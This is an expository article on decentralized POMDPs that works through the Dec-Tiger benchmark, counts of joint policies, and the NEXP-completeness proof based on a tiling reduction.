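# Decentralized POMDPs: planning for teams with separate observations, and the four main subclasses

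## What is a decentralized POMDP?

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team whose members work toward one goal while each acts on its own observations. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control theory use it to plan for groups of robots, networks of sensors, and computers that send data over a shared channel. The team members are called agents, and an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a robot, a router or a person. Time passes in discrete steps. What happens and what the agents observe both depend partly on chance, and a single number, the reward, measures how well the team does at each step.

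*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) illustrates the problem with two robots that remove trash from an office building. One robot can carry a small trash can, but a large can needs both. Each robot knows its own battery level but not its partner's. A robot cannot tell whether a distant can is full, and it loses sight of its partner beyond a certain range. Constant radio contact would overload the office's wireless network and waste energy. So each robot has to decide from its own experience where to go next, when to recharge, and whether its partner is likely to turn up at the large can.

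The Dec-POMDP extends two older models, both of which describe a single agent.

### One agent that sees the state: the MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that always knows the state of its surroundings, meaning everything about the present that matters for the task. For example, a robot in a maze might always know which square it occupies and earn a reward for reaching the exit.

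An MDP has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a horizon h, the number of steps the agent acts for. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that sees the state can ignore the past.

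A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it assigns an action to every state at every step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A method known as dynamic programming finds it by working backwards. At the last step, the best action in each state is simply the one with the highest immediate reward. At any earlier step t, the planner also counts what comes afterwards:

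Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

Here Vₜ(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from step t onward if it is in state s. The planner goes through all the states once for each step of the horizon, so the work is proportional to the number of steps times the size of the tables for T and R. The planner is given these tables, whereas a reinforcement learning agent starts without them and learns by trial and error.

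### One agent with imperfect sensors: the POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the assumption that the agent sees the state. A trash-collecting robot that cannot tell whether a can is full until it drives to it faces a POMDP. The model adds a set Ω of possible observations and an observation function O, where O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. It also adds an initial distribution b₀, the probability of starting in each state.

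In place of the state, the agent keeps a belief b, a probability for every state given all it has done and observed. After action a and observation o, it computes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of s′ before the observation arrives. Multiplying by O then shifts weight toward states that make the observation likely. The denominator, the overall probability of o, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

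For example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open a door or listen, and when it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the agent's belief unchanged. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85. If it listens again and hears the same thing, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

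Suppose the reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for each act of listening. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −45 before any listening, −6.5 after one sound from the left, and about +6.7 after two. A good policy therefore listens before opening a door, even though listening has a negative reward. Oliehoek and Amato contrast this with classical control theory, in which an estimator typically produces a best guess of the state and a separate controller acts as if that guess were certain.

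The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is useful for its future decisions. Two agents with different histories but the same belief and the same number of steps left can follow the same plan. A POMDP policy can therefore map beliefs, rather than histories, to actions.

### Several agents: the Dec-POMDP

A Dec-POMDP has nine components. The right-hand column of the table lists them for Dec-Tiger, a two-agent version of the tiger puzzle that is a common benchmark. The numbers come from Oliehoek and Amato.

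| Component | Meaning | In Dec-Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, …, n | The members of the team | Two agents |
| States, S | The possible situations | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| Joint actions, A = A₁ × … × Aₙ | Lists with one action for each agent | Each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door |
| Transition function, T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | The tiger stays put if both listen; if anyone opens a door, the puzzle starts afresh with the tiger behind a random door |
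| Joint observations, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ | Lists with one observation for each agent | Each agent hears the tiger on the left or on the right |
| Observation function, O | The probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the new state | If both listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85; otherwise the sounds are pure chance |
| Reward function, R | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | −2 if both listen, +20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door |
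| Horizon, h | The number of steps | For example, three |
| Initial distribution, b₀ | The probability of each state at the start | One half for each side |

With n = 1 the definition collapses into that of a POMDP.

The agents are a team because they share a single reward function. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002, reposted 2011) assume only that team members have a common goal and no private ones. They deliberately leave out richer ideas of teamwork, such as mutual commitment, and treat these as possible means to a higher reward. If each agent has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. Such a game generally has no single best joint policy, so analysts look for equilibria instead.

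### One step, and what stays hidden

Suppose the tiger is on the left and nobody has acted yet. Both agents' policies begin with listening, so the joint action is ⟨listen, listen⟩. The tiger stays where it is and the team's reward is −2. The environment then emits a joint observation. With probability 0.7225 both agents hear the tiger on the left, with probability 0.0225 both hear it on the right, and with probability 0.255 they hear different sides. Suppose the outcome is ⟨left, right⟩, so agent 1 receives only "left" and agent 2 receives only "right". Each agent adds its own action and observation to its local history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Its policy then gives the next action.

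Agent 1 has good reason to think the tiger is on the left, and agent 2 has equally good reason to think it is on the right, but neither can tell that they disagree. Anyone who had both observations would again consider the two sides equally likely.

The agents do not see each other's actions either. In Dec-Tiger, if agent 2 opens a door while agent 1 listens, the problem resets, but agent 1 hears a sound like any other and cannot tell that anything has changed. The agents usually do not see the reward. Oliehoek and Amato exclude it because it can carry information about the state that the observations lack. For example, a Dec-Tiger agent that listened and then saw any reward other than −2 could infer that its partner had opened a door. A designer who wants the agents to know the reward has to include it in their observations.

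The basic model also has no separate channel for messages, but agents can still communicate by changing the world. For example, if one agent can mark a blackboard and another can observe the mark, the mark can serve as a message.

Because of these gaps, an individual agent cannot compute the POMDP's belief update. The update takes an action and an observation as inputs, but in a team both are joint, and each agent knows only its own action and observation. An agent in a Dec-POMDP therefore generally has to act on its local history.

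A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy π, which consists of one policy per agent, fixed before execution, each mapping that agent's own information to its actions. Its value is the expected total reward,

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) | b₀, π ],

where aₜ is the joint action at step t. For Dec-Tiger with three steps, one optimal joint policy gives both agents the same instructions: listen twice, then open the door away from the tiger if both sounds came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. The team can expect a total of about 5.19. Each agent follows its instructions without ever learning what the other heard.

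Often a single computer with access to the whole model computes the joint policy in advance and gives each agent its part. The agents then act separately. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2013) points out that the model allows any planning method, as long as each agent can carry out its policy using local information. Most work also assumes that every agent knows the model, meaning all the tables above, so agents are uncertain about what has happened to the others but not about how the world works.

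### Where the model comes from

Economists studied teams of this sort well before computer scientists did. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) traces the subject to the team theory of Jacob Marschak (1955) and Roy Radner (1962), and to Hans Witsenhausen's work on decentralized stochastic control in the early 1970s. In the early team models, each member of an organization received different information and made one choice, and a common payoff depended on all the choices. Control theorists faced the same problem in systems that change over time, where several controllers act on different measurements.

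The name "decentralized POMDP" comes from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000, reposted 2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. One of their motivating examples was a pair of robots pushing a box, where exchanging messages takes time away from pushing. They proved that planning for such a pair is harder than planning for one agent or for several agents with identical information. They also noted that Peshkin and colleagues had used essentially the same model in 2000 under the name "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game". Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) published an enlarged journal version with the same title, which later work usually cites.

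Also in 2002, Pynadath and Tambe proposed a closely related model that drew more directly on economics. They started from a one-round team model that the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho had described in 1980, in which the state determines each member's observation. They extended it to many steps and allowed for noisy sensors. Oliehoek and Amato call the resulting model, the multiagent team decision problem (MTDP), "essentially equivalent" to the Dec-POMDP. A second version, the COM-MTDP, adds explicit messages and a penalty for sending them.

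Definitions still differ in small ways. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues start with one known state, whereas Oliehoek and Amato start with a probability distribution over states. Sinha and colleagues assume the agents observe something before their first action, and they study agents with too little memory to store a full history.

### Complexity classes in plain words

Researchers compare these models by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem. They use complexity theory, which deals with yes-or-no questions, so they restate the planning problem as whether there is a joint policy with a value of at least K. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

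P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. When researchers call a problem tractable, they usually mean that it is in P.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check the 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

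PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every candidate solution in turn and reuse the same memory each time.

NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is like NP except that a proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. Joint policies fit this description because each agent needs an instruction for every local history it might have, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

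A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

P lies within NP, NP within PSPACE, and PSPACE within NEXP. Nobody has settled whether P and NP differ, though Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that they do at 96%. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-complete problem, but this does not mean that all such problems need fully exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that solves 3-SAT, one of the best-known NP-complete problems, in time that grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. P and NEXP, however, have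 been proved to differ.

Over a finite horizon, solving an MDP is P-complete and solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, even if P = NP. These classes describe the worst case, so particular problems in a hard class can still be easy.

### The four subclasses

Much of the research on Dec-POMDPs concerns special cases, in which further assumptions might make planning easier. Four of them have names of their own:

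- In a multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP), every agent sees the full state.
- In a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP), the agents share all their observations at once and at no cost.
- In a decentralized Markov decision process (Dec-MDP), the agents' observations reveal the state when put together, though no single agent need know it.
- In a networked distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP), the agents do not influence each other's states or observations, and the team's reward is a sum over small groups of neighboring agents.

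The list of subclasses varies by author. These four appear below the Dec-POMDP in the taxonomy figure in the *Collaborative Agents* chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*. The 2013 survey by Amato and colleagues has separate sections on the MMDP, the Dec-MDP and the ND-POMDP but mentions the MPOMDP only in passing. It also lists Dec-POMDPs with explicit communication, in which agents choose messages as well as actions and the reward can depend on both.

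The disagreement is partly over what counts as a subclass. Explicit messages do not make the general problem easier in the worst case, as Amato and colleagues themselves note, and an ordinary Dec-POMDP can already represent messages as actions and observations. The MPOMDP is hard to classify because, as Oliehoek and Amato observe, it has exactly the same components as those in the table above. It differs from a Dec-POMDP only in what each agent knows when it acts, which the traditional definition does not specify.

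## How do the team's actions and observations combine into one result?

The agents in a Dec-POMDP choose their actions separately, but their choices together lead to a single sequence of states and a single total reward. To compare joint policies, a planner therefore has to calculate the average total reward of each combination of individual policies.

### Policy trees

A policy tree represents one agent's policy. The root holds the agent's first action and has one branch for each observation the agent might receive. Each branch leads to the agent's next action, which branches in the same way until the last step. In Dec-Tiger, for example, a two-step tree contains three actions: the first action, the one the agent takes if it then hears the tiger on the left, and the one it takes if it hears the tiger on the right. The part of the tree below a branch, called a subtree, is a complete policy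 for the remaining steps.

The branches represent only observations, although an agent's local history also includes its own actions. The tree fixes the action at every point, so an agent that remembers its observations can work out what it did. An agent that sometimes chose at random would also have to remember its actions. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) prove in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic when the horizon is finite, so the team doesn't need randomness in that case.

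### The value of a joint policy

A joint policy consists of one tree per agent, written q = ⟨q₁, …, qₙ⟩. The actions at the roots form the first joint action, a. When the joint observation o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩ arrives, each agent i moves to the subtree below its own observation oᵢ. Let q[o] be the resulting list of subtrees. If the present state is s, the team's expected total reward is

V(s, q) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ Σₒ T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | a, s′) · V(s′, q[o])

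The first term is the immediate reward for the joint action. The rest multiplies the probability of each next state s′ and joint observation o by the value of the subtrees the agents would then follow, and sums over all such pairs. At the last step there are no subtrees, so the value is R(s, a). Since the team starts in a random state, the value of the joint policy is the average of V(s, q) over the initial distribution b₀.

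This equation evaluates trees that the planner has already picked, so unlike the MDP equation, it has no maximization. One agent's tree has no value of its own, because the reward, the next state and the observations all depend on the joint action, so the equation has to evaluate the agents' trees together.

The sum runs over joint observations, which no agent receives. The planner can still compute it because it considers every possibility in advance. However, each agent's next subtree can depend only on that agent's own observation, which rules out most of the team's possible responses. After both Dec-Tiger agents have listened once, there are four possible joint observations and nine possible joint actions. A central controller could match actions to observations in 9⁴ = 6,561 ways. Two separate agents can produce only 81 of these, because each has nine ways of responding to its own sound.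 The others require an agent to react to a sound that only its partner heard.

### How the agents affect one another

If the agents did not affect one another, the planner could solve a separate POMDP for each one and add up the values. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, who introduced Dec-Tiger in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), point out that this fails if the agents interact through the transition function, the observation function or the reward function. A problem can have any one of these interactions without the others.

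Agents interact through the transition function when the next state depends on what several of them do. In the Broadcast Channel benchmark, which Oliehoek and Amato describe, two computers share a communication channel, and the state records which of them has a message waiting. If both send at once, the messages collide. In Dec-Tiger, either agent can reset the puzzle for both by opening a door.

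Observations interact when one agent's observation carries information about another's. This can happen because the agents share a source of error, as when a passing truck drowns out two microphones. In Dec-Tiger, the agents mishear independently given the tiger's position, but their observations are still correlated because both hear the same tiger. Before listening, an agent has no idea which side its partner will hear. If it then hears the tiger on the left, the probability that its partner heard the same is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The agent is therefore more confident about where the tiger is (0.85) than about what its partner heard.

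One agent's action can also affect how much another agent learns. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that opens a door makes both its own and its partner's next observation uninformative.

Rewards interact when the team's reward is not the sum of separate rewards for each agent. Suppose each agent in Dec-Tiger earned the rewards of the single-agent puzzle (+10, −100 and −1). The published table agrees with the sum of these figures in four cases and departs from it in two:

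| Joint action | Team reward | Sum of individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, one opens the treasure door | +9 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens the tiger's door | −101 | −101 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 | −200 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −90 |

The penalty is much smaller when both agents meet the tiger than when one meets it alone, so they have reason to open the same door, even though it may be the wrong one.

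Changing a single entry of this kind can change the whole solution. Nair and colleagues also give a second reward table, in which the penalty is 0 instead of −50 if both agents open the right-hand door and find the tiger. If both agents open that door without listening, the expected reward is now ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10, compared with −15 under the original table. Over two steps, their best joint policy is to do this twice, for an expected total of 20. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the expected reward is −46 under either table, so opening the right-hand door is a good choice only if both agents do it.

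### Actions that inform a teammate

The value equation also covers communication through changes to the world. An action affects the next state, which affects what a teammate observes, and that observation determines which subtree the teammate follows. An action can therefore be worth taking solely for the information it gives a teammate.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Agent 1 looks inside the boxes at the first step. At the second step it can mark a blackboard, which reduces the team's reward by 1. Agent 2 sees the blackboard but not the parcel, and opens one box at the third step. The team gets a reward of 10 if that box contains the parcel. If agent 1 never marks the blackboard, agent 2 has to guess, and the team's expected reward is 5. Now suppose agent 1 marks the blackboard only when the parcel is in box A, and agent 2 opens box A if it sees a mark and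 box B otherwise. The team then always finds the parcel and loses 1 for the mark half the time, so its expected reward is 9.5.

The mark's meaning depends entirely on the two policies. If both agents reverse the convention, so that a mark stands for box B, the team still expects 9.5, but if only one does, agent 2 always opens the wrong box and the team expects −0.5. Sinha and colleagues list the need to coordinate both signals and the actions that earn reward directly among the basic difficulties of Dec-POMDPs.

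An action can both advance the task and inform a teammate. A trash-collecting robot that waits beside a large can is ready to help lift it, and a partner close enough to see the robot waiting has reason to think the can is full.

### Two steps of the decentralized tiger problem

With only one step to act, the agents in Dec-Tiger should both listen, for a reward of −2. They have no information yet, so the expected reward is −15 if they open the same door, −46 if one opens a door while the other listens, and −100 if they open different doors.

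With two steps, they could listen both times, for a total of −4. A more ambitious plan is for both agents to listen once and then open the door away from the sound. Suppose the tiger is on the left. The first joint action earns −2 and leaves the tiger where it is. The second step then depends on the joint observation:

| What the agents heard | Probability | What they do | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
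| Both heard the left side | 0.7225 | Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both heard the right side | 0.0225 | Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They heard different sides | 0.255 | They open different doors | −100 |

The value is therefore

V = −2 + 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −14.175

The calculation for a tiger on the right is a mirror image, so −14.175 is the value of the joint policy as a whole.

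The loss comes from the cases in which the agents hear different sides, because they then open different doors and one of them finds the tiger. These cases subtract 25.5 from the total, while the cases in which they hear the same side add only 13.325.

One sound is too little evidence for an agent to act on. Two matching sounds would be enough, but each agent hears only one of the team's two. If the agents could compare what they heard, they would open a door only if the sounds matched.

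A compromise in which one agent opens a door and the other keeps listening has a value of −9.5. Opening a door at the first step doesn't help either, because it gives an average reward of −15 or lower and leaves the agents with no useful information for the second step. None of the 729 possible joint policies has a value higher than −4, so the team's best two-step plan is to listen twice.

### Three steps and more

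A third step makes it worthwhile to open a door. In the optimal policy from the previous section, each agent listens twice and then opens a door only if its two sounds agree. At the last step, it therefore opens the treasure door with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, opens the tiger's door with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and listens with probability 0.255. Given the tiger's position, the two agents' errors are independent, so the planner can multiply these figures to find the probability of each joint action at the last step:

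| Joint action at step three | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.440 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens the tiger's door, one listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |

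The contributions add up to 9.19, and subtracting 4 for the first two steps leaves 5.19. The probability that the agents open different doors has fallen from about 25% to about 3%, even though neither agent knows any more about what its partner has heard. Each agent waits for stronger evidence of its own, which also makes its partner's action easier to predict.

Adding steps can lower the team's optimal expected reward. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives an optimal value of only 4.80 for four steps. The agents can reach it by listening three times and opening a door only if all three sounds came from the same side. The extra sound raises the expected reward at the last step from 9.19 to 10.80, but listening for it lowers the total by 2, and no action lets the agents skip a step without a penalty.

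For longer horizons, "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*" (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) reports values of 10.38 for six steps, 9.99 for seven and 15.18 for ten. The method is approximate, so the team can achieve these values, but they may not be the best possible.

The same totals result from playing short games one after another. After three steps, each agent can forget everything and start again, whether or not anyone has opened a door, because the three-step policy does equally well wherever the tiger is. Two three-step games are worth 2 × 5.19 = 10.38. A three-step game and a four-step game are together worth 9.99, and two three-step games followed by a four-step game are worth 15.18.

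### How many joint policies there are

A planner could find the best joint policy by applying the value equation to every joint policy, but the number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. A two-step tree for Dec-Tiger contains three nodes, each assigned one of three actions, so each agent has 3³ = 27 possible trees. To build a three-step tree, the planner picks a root action and then one of the 27 two-step trees for each of the two observations, which gives 3 × 27² = 2,187 trees. Each further step squares the number of trees and then triples it.

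| Horizon | Actions in each tree | Trees for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 63 | about 1.14 × 10³⁰ | about 1.31 × 10⁶⁰ |

In general, an agent with $|\Omega_i|$ possible observations, where $|\Omega_i|$ is at least two, needs an action for $1 + |\Omega_i| + \dots + |\Omega_i|^{h-1}$ observation histories. This sum equals $(|\Omega_i|^h - 1)/(|\Omega_i| - 1)$. With $|A_i|$ actions to choose from at each place, the number of policies for agent $i$ is

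$$|A_i|^{\frac{|\Omega_i|^h - 1}{|\Omega_i| - 1}}$$

The number of joint policies is the product of the agents' individual policy counts. If all $n$ agents have the same numbers of actions and observations, this product equals one agent's count with its exponent multiplied by $n$. The number of joint policies is therefore exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the horizon, because the horizon appears in an exponent within the exponent.

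The number of joint policies grows faster when agents have more possible observations. Oliehoek and Amato cite Cooperative Box Pushing, a benchmark in which two robots have four actions and five observations each. It has about 17 million joint policies for two steps, 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ for four and 2 × 10⁴⁷⁰³ for six.

The formula already excludes many duplicate policies. If a policy also had to specify an action for histories that the agent's own choices make impossible, each Dec-Tiger agent would have 3⁴³ (about 3 × 10²⁰) three-step policies instead of 2,187.

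The number of states does not appear in the formula. It matters only when the planner evaluates a joint policy, and Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) note in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* that this work grows only in proportion to the number of states. Dec-Tiger has just two states, yet trying every joint policy is infeasible beyond a few steps.

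When agents are interchangeable, some joint policies are equivalent. In Dec-Tiger, swapping the two agents' trees leaves the value unchanged, so only 378 of the 729 two-step joint policies need to be evaluated. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, use this symmetry for larger teams by recording only how many agents follow each tree. For ten interchangeable agents with 27 trees each, this reduces about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies to about 254 million. If the horizon and the numbers of actions, observations and agent types are fixed, the count grows only polynomially with team size. However, the number of trees for each agent still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

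## Why is planning for a decentralized team so hard?

A single agent also has a doubly exponential number of policy trees, but a POMDP planner can avoid searching them one by one by working backwards from the last step and treating all histories that lead to the same belief alike. A Dec-POMDP planner cannot simply do this for each agent in turn, because an agent's belief depends on what its teammates have done.

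### An agent's belief depends on its partner's policy

Suppose a Dec-Tiger agent has listened twice and heard the tiger on the left both times. Given this same history, the probability that the tiger is on the left depends on what the agent's partner did. If the partner also listened twice, the probability is about 0.97. If the partner opened a door at the first step, the first sound was random, so only the second one counts and the probability is 0.85. If the partner opened a door at the second step, the tiger has just moved to a random side and the probability is 0.5.

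An agent that knows its partner's policy can work out how likely each case is. The agents can know the whole joint policy by the time they act, but during planning it has not been chosen yet. The planner needs the partner's policy to compute the agent's beliefs, and it needs those beliefs to choose the agent's policy. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the planner cannot choose either policy first.

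One approach is to fix the partner's policy and find the agent's best response, the policy that works best for the agent given what the partner does. This is a POMDP, but a large one, because the agent has to estimate its partner's history as well as the state. That history determines what the partner will do next. Under the optimal three-step policy for Dec-Tiger, even an agent that knew where the tiger was would see only a 72% chance that its partner will open the treasure door at the last step. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, call the combined estimate of state and partner history a multiagent belief and note that computing it exactly is usually infeasible. The resulting policy is also best only for the partner policy that the planner fixed.

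Another approach is for each agent to model how its partner thinks. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi developed this idea as the interactive POMDP, in which an agent's belief covers both the state and its partner's beliefs. But the partner is also forming beliefs about the agent, which include beliefs about the partner, and so on without end. Stopping at a fixed depth makes the calculation possible. However, Seuken and Zilberstein point out in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (2005) that an agent that reasons to a fixed depth can mispredict a partner that reasons further. They suspected that at any depth there are problems in which the loss is arbitrarily large, but left the question open.

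In general, each agent's policy has to assign actions to whole local histories. Control theorists say such a team has a non-classical information structure. Sinha and colleagues explain that this rules out standard dynamic programming, which relies on a single decision-maker who remembers everything observed so far.

The planner also cannot choose an agent's actions one history at a time. In a POMDP, the best action after hearing "left" does not depend on the best action after hearing "right", so the planner can optimize each separately. In a two-agent team, agent 1's action after "left" has to work whether agent 2 heard "left" or "right", so its value depends on what agent 2 does in both cases. Agent 2's actions also have to suit what agent 1 does after "right". The planner therefore has to choose both agents' actions for all histories together.

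### The theorem and its conditions

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in the 1980s that a simple decentralized decision problem is NP-complete with just two decision-makers. Planning for a decentralized team over many steps therefore had to be at least that hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is much harder. For any fixed number of agents of two or more, deciding whether a joint policy has a value of at least K is NEXP-complete if the horizon is finite and smaller than the number of states.

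Keeping the horizon below the number of states ensures that no history is much longer than the input, because the input includes tables that grow with the number of states. Without this condition, a planner could write a horizon of one billion in ten digits, but a history could contain one billion observations. The problem would still be NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NEXP, but it might not belong to NEXP.

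Since two agents are enough, large teams are not the source of the difficulty.

### Checking a joint policy takes exponential time

To show that the problem belongs to NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues describe how a computer could check a proposed joint policy. The policy is a table that lists an action for every local history of every agent, and under the condition on the horizon it is at most exponentially large. The computer can then treat the team as one agent that receives joint observations. It goes through every sequence of joint observations, computes the belief after each one, and uses these beliefs to calculate the expected total reward. If the total is at least K, the answer is yes. There are exponentially many sequences, so the check takes exponential time.

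For example, a joint policy for ten steps of Dec-Tiger contains 2,046 actions, 1,023 for each agent. A laptop can check one such policy quickly, because there are only 4⁹ = 262,144 possible sequences of joint observations before the last action. But there are 3²⁰⁴⁶ joint policies, or about 10⁹⁷⁶, which is far too many to check one by one.

### The tiling problem

The other half of the theorem is that planning for two agents is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues proved this by translating a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete into a planning problem.

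The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles can cover an n × n board under certain rules. There are several types of tile and an unlimited supply of each. One list gives the pairs of types that may sit side by side, and another gives the pairs that may sit one above the other. The top left square must have a tile of type 0. A tiling that obeys all these rules is called consistent.

The tiling puzzle is hard because a short description can specify a huge board. The number n is written in binary, so n = 1,024 takes only eleven digits, but the board has more than a million squares. Each further digit doubles n and quadruples the number of squares. The rules can also make each row of tiles represent a computer's memory one step after the row above, so a tiling puzzle can encode any problem in NEXP.

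Bernstein and colleagues gave the simpler version of the translation in 2000. It turns the puzzle into a Dec-POMDP with two agents:

1. The environment draws two squares at random, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the digits of its own square, and agent 2 sees only the digits of its own. For n = 1,024 this takes 40 steps, during which the agents have nothing to decide.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its square.
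3. The environment tests the two answers. If the agents have the same square, they must name the same type. If agent 2's square is immediately to the right of agent 1's, or immediately below it, the rules must allow the two types in those positions. If agent 1 has the top left square, it must name type 0. The reward is 0 if the answers pass every test that applies, and −1 otherwise.

If a consistent tiling exists, both agents can memorize it before they start and give the tile it shows for their square. They then pass every test, and their expected reward is 0.

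Now suppose the agents have a joint policy with an expected reward of 0. No reward is ever positive, so they must pass the tests for every pair of squares that the environment could draw. They sometimes get the same square, so their two tables of answers must be identical. They sometimes get neighboring squares, so this common table must satisfy the rules everywhere on the board, which makes it a consistent tiling. The team can therefore achieve a value of at least 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

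The agents need a tiling of the whole board only because they cannot compare squares. A central controller that saw both squares would have an easy task. It could name almost any two tiles if the squares were far apart, or any allowed pair if they were neighbors, and it could give different answers for the same square on different occasions. A separate agent sees only its own square, so its answer has to fit whatever square its partner may have been given.

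### How the environment tests the answers with little memory

The environment's state cannot record the two squares. On a board with n = 1,024 there are about a trillion pairs, and a planning problem with a state for each pair would be exponentially larger than the puzzle it came from. The translation would then be inefficient, and the proof would fail.

Instead, the state records only a few facts about how the squares are related, and the environment updates these facts as each digit appears. For example, the environment can check whether one column number is one more than another by comparing their digits from right to left. Columns 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in binary, so the pairs of digits are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whenever the second number is one more than the first, the comparison gives zero or more (1, 0) pairs, then a single (0, 1), then only equal digits. The state needs to record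 only which part of this pattern the comparison has reached. Similar records show whether the squares are the same, whether one is directly below the other, and whether agent 1 has the top left corner. The number of states then grows only as a power of the number of digits in n.

### Separation alone causes the hardness

In this version of the translation, neither agent sees how the two squares are related. Even someone with both agents' observations could not fully determine the state, so the hidden information might be what makes the problem hard.

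Bernstein and colleagues ruled this out for teams of three or more by adding a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action, which has no effect. The team's observations together reveal the state, so the problem is a Dec-MDP, but the other two agents gain no information. This method does not work for a team of two, and that case was still open in 2000.

Bernstein and colleagues settled it in 2002 with a more elaborate translation. Each part of the state must now be visible to at least one of the two agents, but an agent that learned how the squares were related before naming its tile could tailor its answer. In the new version, the agents therefore receive their squares and name their tiles first. They then repeat the digits of their squares, and the environment uses these digits to work out how the squares are related, after the agents can no longer change their answers.

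The agents could cheat by repeating the wrong digits. To prevent this, the environment randomly picks one digit of each agent's square at the start, stores it, and shows the digit and its position only to the other agent. The two agents together can therefore see everything the environment has stored, but neither knows which of its own digits will be checked. Any wrong digit might be the checked one and earn −1, so a policy with an expected reward of 0 must repeat every digit correctly.

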